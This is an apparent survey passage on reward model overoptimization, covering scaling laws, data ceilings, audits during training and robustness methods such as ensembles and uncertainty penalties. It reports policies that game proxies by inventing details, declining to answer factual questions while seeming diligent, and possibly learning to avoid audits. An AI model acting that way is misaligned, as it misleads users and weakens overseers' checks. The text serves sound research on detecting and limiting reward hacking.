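*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design. The gold model was the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained the proxies on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

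With both methods, the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell while the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the gain in gold score. These formulas fitted the results well:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. According to the formulas, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain disappears at four times the peak's KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain disappears at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000 (5.9 nats), and it then correctly predicted gold scores up to n = 60,000 (10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold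 very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy chose "A sponge" (gold score 0.48) from the first 10 responses, a sentence about a tornado (−0.34) from the first 100, and an answer about a pothole (0.55) from 30,000.

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, and only b shrank. More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons improved results, but four passes through the same comparisons were no better than one.

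Policy size mattered less. A policy with six billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, by contrast, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that larger policies peaked earlier when trained to write stories against a reward model that generates reasoning before its verdict. Their largest policy, with eight billion parameters, peaked around step 130, one with four billion around step 320, and two smaller ones near the end of the 460 steps. Training steps and KL divergence are different measures, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

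Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty therefore affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

In these experiments, PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a divergence of 10 nats represents different amounts of optimisation for the two methods. They looked more alike in a plot of gold score against proxy score, where PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

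Part of the gap between the scores comes from ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Responses that score 2 above the mean on the proxy will then average 1 above the mean on the gold reward. This noise halves the improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues link it to the constant a, and attribute the eventual decline, described by b, mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better at the lengths found in that data but not at much greater lengths. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it separately.

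True reward need not rise and then fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also describes DPO and similar methods. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises an analysis of inference-time methods by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true reward can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

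The closed form of the optimal policy helps explain the variety. The derivative of the average true reward with respect to 1/β is the covariance between the true and learned rewards over the current policy's responses. Average true reward therefore rises with further optimisation as long as this covariance is positive, and peaks where it reaches zero. A test on the reference policy's responses can show whether average true reward will rise or fall at first, but not where it will change direction.

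### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model of selection. There is a large pool of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The data consist of M comparisons between pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The reference policy also ignores the rewards, and the trained policy may have an average KL divergence from it of at most K. Its average gain in gold reward then satisfies

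gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain twice. The limit from K uses a general inequality: the average of any function f under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the second. Take f to be t times the reward above the mean, for some positive t. Under the reference policy, the average of exp(f) is at most exp(t²σ²/2), because the rewards are normal. Hence t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and choosing the best value, t = √(2K)/σ, gives

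gain ≤ σ · √(2K).

For the limit from M, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one brings no gain on average. The policy therefore cannot do better than to pick the best suitable response among those compared, or to settle for an average one if they are all below average. Call the resulting reward above the mean Z. Since exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t · reward above the mean) over the suitable compared responses, and there are at most 2pM of these on average,

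average of exp(tZ) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of the left-hand side. Choosing the best t as before gives

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · log(1 + 2pM)).

With p = 1, the limit is 4.17σ for 3,000 comparisons and 5.16σ for 300,000, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by only 24%. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with log(pM), to make use of the data without optimising further than the data can support.

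They also prove that a suitable dataset and proxy can come within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when K and the data are large. The construction takes roughly √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which is enough to rank them all. The proxy in the proof gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons. With such a proxy, the average gold and proxy scores are equal for every policy, so more optimisation cannot lower the average gold reward. The theory therefore explains a plateau, but a decline requires a proxy whose scores are systematically wrong.

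To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They used a four-billion-parameter model to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and divided each prompt's responses into 300 pairs. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested each proxy on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. They repeated the analysis with exponential tilting, which approximates the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalised objective by weighting each response by the exponential of its scaled proxy score.

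The table shows the share of variance (R²) that each of four formulas explains in the results for the smallest proxy. In the noisy condition, labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them.

| Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| Noiseless | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
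| Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |

The data clearly rule out growth proportional to M or √M. They don't distinguish √(log M) from log M for this proxy, with adjusted p-values between 0.39 and 1. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. The practical difference is small. If both curves pass through the same results at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, increasing to 30 million would add 74% of the rise between those two points under log M and 59% under √(log M).

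The experiment supports the shape of the formula better than the theory behind it. None of the test responses appeared in the comparisons, so the theory, taken literally, predicts no gain. Aouad and colleagues interpret p loosely, as a measure of how well comparisons generalise from one prompt to another, but its value is unknown and the ceiling depends on it. Best-of-8,192 corresponds to 8.0 nats, so with p = 1 the ceiling would be the same for every dataset above about 1,500 comparisons. The amount of data would set the limit throughout the experiment only if p were below about 0.005. The formula also fitted even though the gold rewards of responses to a single prompt were not exactly normally distributed.

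The number of prompts rose with the number of comparisons, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts. A developer without a gold model could not pick the best n as the experiment did. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training for future work.

### What a trained policy learns to exploit

Best-of-n and tilting can only choose among responses that the reference policy already produces. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning and found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the reference. Best-of-256 has a KL divergence of at most 4.5 nats, whereas the trained policies reached 112 to 261 nats.

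Wang and colleagues used policies and proxies with one to two billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The gold reward was the average of two reward models with eight billion parameters. They trained all the proxies on a pool of pairs to which the three families contributed equally. The Qwen proxy learned faster, so they trained it on only 3,000 pairs for the main experiment. The Qwen and Llama proxies then each ordered 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly.

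The paper borrows the term "rent" from economics for the part of the proxy score that is not matched by the gold score. Its main measure is the capture index, which is 1 minus the gain in gold score divided by the gain in proxy score, both in standard deviations. The index is 0 if the gold score rose as much as the proxy score, 1 if the gold score did not change, and above 1 if it fell. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning with a beta of 0.005, the index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen policies and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama policies. Ordinary noise explains some of this, because the proxies' scores had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold reward, which would by itself give an index of about 0.3 for normally distributed scores.

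Gold reward levelled off in these runs instead of collapsing, and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty. A run with a penalty weight (beta) of 0.001 lost 0.067, and runs with a beta of 0.01 or 0.05 lost at most 0.007. This is weak evidence, because each of these settings had only one run and some of the main runs lost more than the run with the weakest penalty.

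The choice of proxy had a much larger effect on what the policies learned. Wang and colleagues asked about 300 things that do not exist, such as invented laws and studies, and asked 300 ordinary factual questions.

| Policy | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reinforcement learning | 83% | 10% |
| Llama before reinforcement learning | 95% | 21% |
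| Qwen trained on the Qwen proxy | 97% | 10% |
| Llama trained on the Qwen proxy | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen trained on the Llama proxy | 17% | 67% |
| Llama trained on the Llama proxy | 30% | 98% |

When scoring responses from the original policies, the Qwen proxy rated confidently made-up answers above admissions of uncertainty. The Llama proxy favoured responses that appeared diligent, and the policies trained on it typically explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. The Llama policy's share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. The two proxies had the same accuracy on held-out pairs but led to nearly opposite faults, neither of which could be predicted from that accuracy.

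Neither proxy penalised a policy for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, although the gold reward for such answers was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Training did not make this agreement more common. A proxy that scores two kinds of response about equally does not push the policy towards either, however bad one of them is.

Results on formatting show that best-of-n is an incomplete substitute for training. Wang and colleagues stripped the formatting from responses without changing the words, then scored them again. With the Qwen policy and the Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for 35% of the unsupported gain by the end of training, but none of the unsupported gain under best-of-n.

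Proxies scored responses from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but this did not make them easier for policies from that family to exploit. At 4 nats under reinforcement learning, the capture index differed by only 0.002 between same-family and different-family pairings of proxy and policy, with a confidence interval of about 0.1 either way. The amount of training data mattered more. Under best-of-64, the average capture index was 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 preference pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000.

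### Auditing some responses during training

Wang and colleagues also tested whether occasional access to the gold reward could limit exploitation. In these runs, each response had a fixed chance of being audited. Unaudited responses received their proxy scores. Audited responses received their gold scores, minus a fine if the proxy score exceeded the gold score by more than a set tolerance. The fine was the excess beyond that tolerance multiplied by a fine rate. To compare frequent mild audits with rare severe ones, the researchers kept the product of the audit probability and the fine rate equal to 1. For example, a response that exceeded the tolerance by 0.1 standard deviations would have a 2% chance of losing 5 points or, with more frequent audits, a 20% chance of losing half a point.

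Because training now used the gold reward, Wang and colleagues evaluated each trained policy by having two other language models compare its responses with those from before reinforcement learning.

| Responses audited | Fine rate | Win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
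| All | 0 | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Across the three rows with fines, the win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the improvement came between audit frequencies of 2% and 5%. The rare, severe fines halved the capture index but hardly improved the judges' verdict. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because a few heavily fined responses dominated the updates in which they appeared.

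Frequent audits also put more gold reward into training. At an audit rate of 5%, a run with audits but no fines added 1.4 points, which suggests that the extra gold reward explains only a small part of the benefit at that rate. There was no such control at 20%.

Targeting audits at responses on which the Qwen and Llama proxies disagreed gave a win rate of 73.1%. These audits covered 8.2% of responses instead of the planned 5% because disagreement grew during training. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the audit threshold, which might mean that the policy was learning to avoid audits, but the difference from random audits was not statistically clear. A length penalty (60.4%) and an ensemble of two proxies (61.4%) both had lower win rates than using no audits.

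In real training, the auditor would have to be a person or a more reliable model. Auditing 5% of responses, as in this experiment, would require about 15,000 judgements over 600 steps of 512 responses each. The result that frequent mild correction works better comes from a single pairing of policy and proxy, both small Qwen models.

### Errors in the gold reward

These experiments treat the gold model as correct by definition, so they measure how well a proxy imitates it, not how well either reflects what people want. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models, which agreed with each other on 91.4% of test pairs. Two outside judges agreed with the average on about 86%. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on votes on Reddit stories. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but the policies it later judged wrote in increasingly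 unusual ways.

Raychev and colleagues' results also show how a gold model and a proxy might share an error. They compared proxies that reason before giving a verdict with proxies that answer at once. Policies trained with the direct proxies reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight settings. Their ratings fell by an average of 60 Elo points from peak to final, compared with 130 for policies trained with the reasoning proxies. But the gold judge also answers directly and belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the proxies. When a larger Qwen judge compared the best outputs of both kinds of policy in two of the settings, the direct proxies' policies won only 42 of 80 comparisons. This is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking, and a judge from the same family may share some of the gold judge's preferences.

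In one setting, 94% of the direct policy's outputs at its peak began with the same line. The gold judge compares two stories at a time, so it cannot detect repetition across prompts. A plot of gold and proxy scores would not show this kind of over-optimisation.

Gold models usually give more consistent labels than people do. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on labels from crowdworkers, from a single GPT-4 prompt, and from a pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. They optimised policies against each reward model and measured win rates with annotators of the same kind. With the human labels and the noisy simulated ones, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With the GPT-4 labels, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. Yet the GPT-4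 labels matched the human majority about as often as an individual person's labels did.

Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation even with perfectly consistent labels, so noisy labels are not necessary for it. But developers who rely on experiments with consistent labels may overestimate how long they can safely optimise with the same number of human judgements.

### A failure that grows along with success

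Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, took the true reward from a physics simulator to avoid the errors of a gold model. They trained robot policies against reward models that score camera images of an attempt at a task. In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The simulator recorded which drawer the robot opened, but the reward model had no access to that record.

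Training against a reward model called Robometer raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate at which the robot failed by opening the wrong (upper) drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own measure of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. A second reward model had the same effect as Robometer. A plot of average true reward would show steady improvement in all these runs.

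The covariance formula above explains this result. Under the closed form, optimisation at first makes an outcome more common if its average learned reward is higher than the average over all attempts. Before training, Robometer gave an average score of 0.64 to successes, 0.61 to wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 to all attempts. Most attempts achieved little and scored about 0.18, so successes and wrong-drawer failures could both become more common as these attempts became rarer. Suppose for simplicity that every attempt received the average score for its outcome. With a beta of 0.5, the closed form would then raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The actual rates after training were 27% and 25%.

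A conventional accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, because most failures were easy to recognise. It scored a random success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

With stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. Luo and colleagues also trained a simpler policy that only chose among 24 fixed noise inputs to the robot's controller. In two of the runs, it settled on the highest-scoring inputs, wrong-drawer failures became dominant, and success fell. The same reward error can therefore cause either the familiar decline in true reward or the hidden growth of one failure, depending on the strength of optimisation.

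The explanation also lets developers check for a particular failure before training. They run the initial policy, label the outcomes, and compare the reward model's average score for that failure with its average for the attempts that the failure could replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube, with a decoy beside it. Luo and colleagues predicted that in one of three arrangements, Robometer would encourage stacking the decoy. Training raised that failure from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they had named and eliminated it in the other two. The check was correct in all nine studies, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training. It requires only 120 to 512 labelled attempts, but developers have to think of the failure first.

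For these tasks, Luo and colleagues could also correct the reward. After each attempt, they used the simulator to return every object the instruction did not mention to its original place, then rendered the images again and scored those instead. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then looked like one that had achieved nothing. Training on the corrected scores raised success by 14.1 points and the wrong-drawer failure by 1.9 points, about the same as training on the true outcome.

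The policies behaved similarly on a physical robot, in 120 trials for each type of training. The wrong-drawer failure occurred in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training against Robometer, and 10.8% after training on the corrected scores.

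## Trials of methods meant to limit the effect of reward errors

Researchers have tested many methods on real language models, but most of these trials cannot show whether a method tolerates a faulty reward model. A policy may win more comparisons because its training limits the effect of reward errors, or because the new loss happens to suit the data. Separating the two explanations requires making the reward model or its training data worse and measuring how much worse the policy gets. Some researchers did this by reversing labels, biasing the choice of pairs, or replacing a good model with a bad one, while others changed neither the model nor the data.

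### Weights from reward margins

Rho tested MADPO on the TL;DR dataset, in which annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. Using 97,712 pairs, Rho fitted a reward model and then trained policies with MADPO, DPO, IPO and β-DPO, all starting from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Gemini 3 Flash compared the resulting summaries on 1,000 held-out examples. It judged each pair once in each order, and a policy won only if both verdicts favoured it.

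Rho reports net win rates (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses) at five sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. MADPO's net win rate was 64.8 to 68.0 points against IPO, 30.9 to 35.0 against DPO and 2.2 to 11.3 against β-DPO. With 1,000 comparisons, a net win rate near zero can vary by about 6 points by chance if there are no ties, or about 5 if 40% are ties. The leads over IPO and DPO are far larger, but the lead over β-DPO is clear only at the highest temperature. The 5- and 6-point margins don't include variation between training runs.

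An ablation tested MADPO's two parts separately, amplifying close preferences and damping obvious ones. Amplification alone had a net win rate of 80.0 to 83.0 points against the model before preference training, compared with 48.3 to 52.4 for damping alone and 42.0 to 44.9 for plain DPO. The full method did about as well as amplification alone at temperatures of 0.25 and above. At temperature 0, the full method led by 5.2 points, which exceeds the margin of error only if at least about 30% of the comparisons were ties.

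The part of MADPO called "amplification" works largely by discarding labels that the reward model disputes, because its weights strengthen agreed labels only modestly but can nearly eliminate disputed ones. On noisy data, this could remove many mistakes, and it may be the real source of the gain. Running plain DPO only on the pairs where the reward model agrees with the annotator would have tested this explanation. A smaller beta might also reproduce some of the gain. Rho tuned beta over 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, but with a c_max of 4 and a beta of 0.01, MADPO treats close pairs roughly as though beta were 0.0025, a value Rho did not test with DPO.

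Because Rho used one reward model throughout, these win rates measure average performance, not robustness. If the benefit comes from discarding disputed labels, it depends on the reward model being right more often than the labels it overrules, since a worse model would discard good labels.

Rho's gradient test looks more like a test of robustness. Rho reversed the labels on pairs with an estimated margin above 7, which made up 30% of the training data, so that the labels strongly contradicted the reward model. With gradient clipping off, MADPO's gradient norm rose by orders of magnitude without its cap but stayed close to DPO's with the cap.

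This result follows almost directly from the definition of the cap, which gives such pairs the ordinary DPO loss. The policy therefore learns from the wrong label at full strength. Rho measured gradient norms here, not the quality of the summaries, and did not degrade the reward model. The reward model was mostly right about these pairs and the labels were wrong, which is the reverse of the situation the stability theorem addresses.

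Rho's reward model almost certainly exaggerated its margins on the training pairs. At least 30% of the pairs had a margin above 7, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 99.9%. Yet when Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare summaries, two raters agreed only 87% of the time even when one system was clearly worse. MADPO can apparently work with exaggerated margins if the threshold suits them, but this doesn't show that it can work with a reward model that ranks pairs wrongly.

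### Reversed labels and biased pairs

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers to varied instructions, with up to 30% of the labels reversed at random. An eight-billion-parameter reward model then compared each policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a policy trained with DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% therefore means the policy is as good as ordinary DPO with no added errors. The table gives averages over three runs.

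| Method | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The researchers gave cDPO and rDPO the true proportion of reversed labels. PLC-DPO, a rival method from 2026, uses the policy's margin to estimate whether each label is right, reversed or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses.

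The flat results for RW-DPO and PLC-DPO are impressive, but neither method achieved them by finding the wrong labels. RW-DPO lowered the weight of only 30 to 31% of the reversed labels, along with 11 to 13% of the correct ones. At the highest rate of reversal, it left about a fifth of all pairs with a wrong label at full weight. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than random corrections would have. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were reversed, so part of their advantage is unrelated to the added errors. Unlike cDPO, both base their corrections on the policy's margins, but the trial does not show why that should help when so many of the labels they adjust are already correct.

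In the same paper's simulations, the true reward is a weighted sum of features, so an error in the learned weights has two parts. An error in their overall size makes every margin too large or too small, while an error in their direction changes which responses rank higher. With random label reversals, RW-DPO cut the total error from 0.63 to 0.38, relative to the size of the true weights, but nearly all of the improvement was in size. The angle between the learned and true weights fell only from 21.9 to 21.7 degrees, compared with 8.6 degrees for a fit to the correct labels. When the simulated annotators erred only on clear-cut pairs, RW-DPO did improve the direction, reducing the angle from 8.6 to 5.3 degrees, close to the 4.5 degrees possible with correct labels.

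These are proper tests of robustness to wrong labels, but they provide little evidence about errors in a separate reward model, because RW-DPO takes its weights from the policy itself.

Fisch and colleagues biased the choice of pairs but not the labels. They trained an "oracle" reward model on the TL;DR data and relabelled every pair with it, which made all the labels correct by definition. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, compared with 61% in the full relabelled data. A reward model trained on a set in which short summaries usually win can learn to favour short summaries, even though every label is correct.

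For each set, Fisch and colleagues trained PaLM 2 policies with several methods and scored the summaries with the oracle. When the longer summary won at most half of the pairs, all the distilled policies did significantly better than those trained with DPO or IPO. Distilling from an ensemble of five reward models generally worked best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the pairs, distilling from a single reward model worked best. Ordinary DPO with the pessimistic KL term added did no better than distillation, so the protection seems to come mainly from matching the reward model's margins. They tried seven values of beta between 0.01 and 100 for every variant of DPO, so a badly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain distillation's advantage.

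When the training data favoured short summaries, the ensemble member that the policy followed most closely was often a reward model trained on a subset that favoured long ones. The policy could avoid the bias towards short summaries because some models in the ensemble did not have it. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single training run brought no improvement.

Without an artificial bias, the ensemble version had almost no advantage over DPO, winning 49.7% of direct comparisons and losing 46.9% on a dataset of helpful dialogue. This contrast makes the TL;DR trial good evidence of robustness to one kind of bias. That trial also comes closest to directly testing reward error, because the selected pairs changed the reward model in a controlled direction. However, the same pairs also trained the policy, and Fisch and colleagues report the share of pairs in which the longer response was preferred,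 but not the size of the resulting error in the scores.

### Deliberately wrong models

Xu and colleagues deliberately used wrong first-stage models, but they tested an estimate rather than a trained policy. They estimated how often people, simulated by a sentiment classifier, would prefer one policy's film reviews to another's. The true rate was 68.1%. The wrong preference model was random numbers between 0 and 1, and the wrong reference policy was the language model before fine-tuning. Over 500 repetitions, the doubly robust estimate had a much smaller error when at least one of the two models was right than when both were wrong, as the theory predicts. With both right, the error was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons.

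Random guessing is a relatively mild form of error. A preference model that guesses at random would put the answer at 50% on average, which is off by 18 percentage points. A model that systematically preferred the worse policy could be much further off, and the correction would then have to remove a larger error.

Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the outputs of trained policies. On TL;DR, doubly robust training beat rDPO in 65.0% of comparisons, cDPO in 63.5% and IPO in 98.5%. They attribute these results partly to an inaccurate reference policy, since the available model was trained on a filtered part of the data. On a dialogue dataset, their method won 57% of comparisons with PPO when both used the same reward model, and did about as well as DPO.

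The comparison with PPO is the most useful of these because two methods received identical scores and one got better results from them. However, it covers only one reward model, whose error is unknown. Xu and colleagues chose the dialogue data because earlier work suggested that its preferences violate the Bradley–Terry assumption. They did not introduce an error of known size, so their policy results measure average performance on data where reward errors are likely.

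### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Changing the loss is one approach. Another is to keep reinforcement learning or best-of-n and change the score that they maximise. If several reward models fitted to the same data disagree about a response, at least one of them must be wrong, so developers can use the disagreement as a warning. A common rule scores a response by

(average of the members' scores) − γ · (variance of the members' scores),

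where γ sets the strength of the penalty. A stricter rule takes the lowest score of any member.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues. They ran the experiments with clean labels and with 25% of the labels wrong. With best-of-n, the conservative rules almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. With PPO, they always reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. These experiments test robustness to reward error because they optimised policies against an imperfect proxy and measured the results with the gold model.

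Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more guarded conclusion in *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. Reward models that were about equally accurate on ordinary test data could give very different scores once a policy had moved away from that data. Averaging their scores reduced reward hacking, and did so more when the models were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. But some faults remained because every model in the ensemble shared them.

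Averaging an ensemble of reward models reduces only the errors that its members don't share. Suppose each member's score contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 and a shared error of the same size. The total error then has a standard deviation of 1.41 for a single model, 1.10 for the average of five, and 1 for the average of infinitely many. The variance penalty doesn't reduce the shared error either, because shared errors cause no disagreement among members.

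This explains why results for ensembles vary so much. Fisch and colleagues had introduced a length bias, and their results improved when the ensemble's members rewarded length differently but not when the members were checkpoints of one model. The two-proxy ensemble of Wang, Du and colleagues did worse than a single proxy. An ensemble also takes more compute, because several reward models have to score every response during training.

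Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid that cost by estimating uncertainty from one reward model. They treat its last layer as a linear function of a feature vector e, the network's internal summary of a prompt and response. The uncertainty of a score is

U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), with M = λI + (sum of e eᵀ over all responses in the comparison data).

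Here b sets the width of the confidence interval and λ is a small constant. U is small when e resembles the feature vectors in the data and large when e points in a direction those vectors rarely cover. Calculating U takes little compute because M stays fixed during policy training.

Their training method, AdvPO, finds the last-layer weights within the confidence region that are least favourable to the policy as a whole, rather than penalising each response separately. If g is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of a set of acceptable reference responses, the worst case lowers the policy's estimated advantage by b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g). This reduction can be much smaller than the average of the individual penalties. For example, if an untested feature is +1 in half of the policy's responses and −1 in the other half, its average is zero and an error in its weight would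 cancel out. AdvPO therefore applies no penalty, while a response-by-response rule would penalise every response.

Zhang and colleagues found that U tracked the gap between gold and proxy scores during PPO training in tests with a known gold reward on the TL;DR and dialogue datasets. They also report that AdvPO improved policies in evaluations assisted by human judges. The first result bears directly on reward error, but the second concerns average performance, which any useful form of regularisation could improve.

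However, the formula for M adds up the features of individual responses, even though comparisons give information only about differences between the responses in a pair. In Zhu and colleagues' counterexample, nearly every comparison is between two responses that share a harmful feature, so the data give almost no information about that feature's weight. With 1,000 comparisons and a negligible λ, AdvPO's formula gives response B, which has only that feature, an uncertainty of 0.03b. Building M from differences would give b, about 32 times as much. The method also assumes that the features are reliable. If the network maps a nonsensical text to an ordinary feature vector, the formula will give it a low uncertainty.

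### Hedging against regret

Pessimism can also make a policy too conservative. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) suggests minimising the worst-case regret instead of maximising the worst-case reward. Regret is the gap in reward between the policy and the best policy for whichever reward function is true. The method allows the true rewards for a prompt to differ from the learned ones by at most δ, summed over all possible responses.

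The worst case is easy to find. To make the policy regret not choosing response y more often, an adversary does best to spend the whole budget on raising y's reward. That raises the reward of always answering y by δ and the policy's own average by δ · π(y). The worst-case regret is therefore

δ + (largest value of r̂(y) − δ · π(y)) − (average of r̂ over π).

To keep it low, the policy has to give some probability to every response that scores nearly as well as the best one.

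In the earlier example, response A scores 1.0 and response B scores 1.3, although A is truly better. With a δ of 1, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret chooses B 65% of the time and A 35%. Maximising the worst-case reward over the same range of rewards leads to an even split, which ignores the scores. When δ is below 0.3, both methods always choose B. Regret minimisation keeps more of the reward model's ranking, which helps when the ranking is right. Here it is wrong, and the average true reward is 0.87 under regret minimisation and 0.90 under the even split.

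Wang, Liu and Blanchet implemented this as a small change to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Their version adds a bonus to responses with a high learned score but a low probability under the current policy. The bonus grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

In a benchmark, the gold reward peaked at only 0.79 when training maximised the worst-case reward. PPO reached 1.20, ordinary GRPO 1.27, and Wang, Liu and Blanchet's method 1.43. Too much pessimism can therefore be worse than none. The comparison tests robustness to one proxy's natural errors. The peaks do not show how quickly the gold reward falls afterwards, and a developer without a gold reward would not know when to stop training.

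There are also theoretical reasons for caution. If training samples a rare response that the reward model badly overrates, that response qualifies for the bonus because it has a high score and a low probability. As δ grows, the ideal policy approaches a uniform distribution over all possible texts, nearly all of which are gibberish. Penalties based on the reference policy instead pull the policy toward a model that writes sensibly. The practical algorithm works with small groups of sampled responses and starts from a trained model, so it may never come near the uniform distribution.

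### Retraining the reward model

All of these methods keep the reward model fixed while the policy changes. Developers can instead collect comparisons of the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model on them, which should improve its coverage of the responses the policy now produces. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that this can go wrong because the policy then determines what the reward model learns next.

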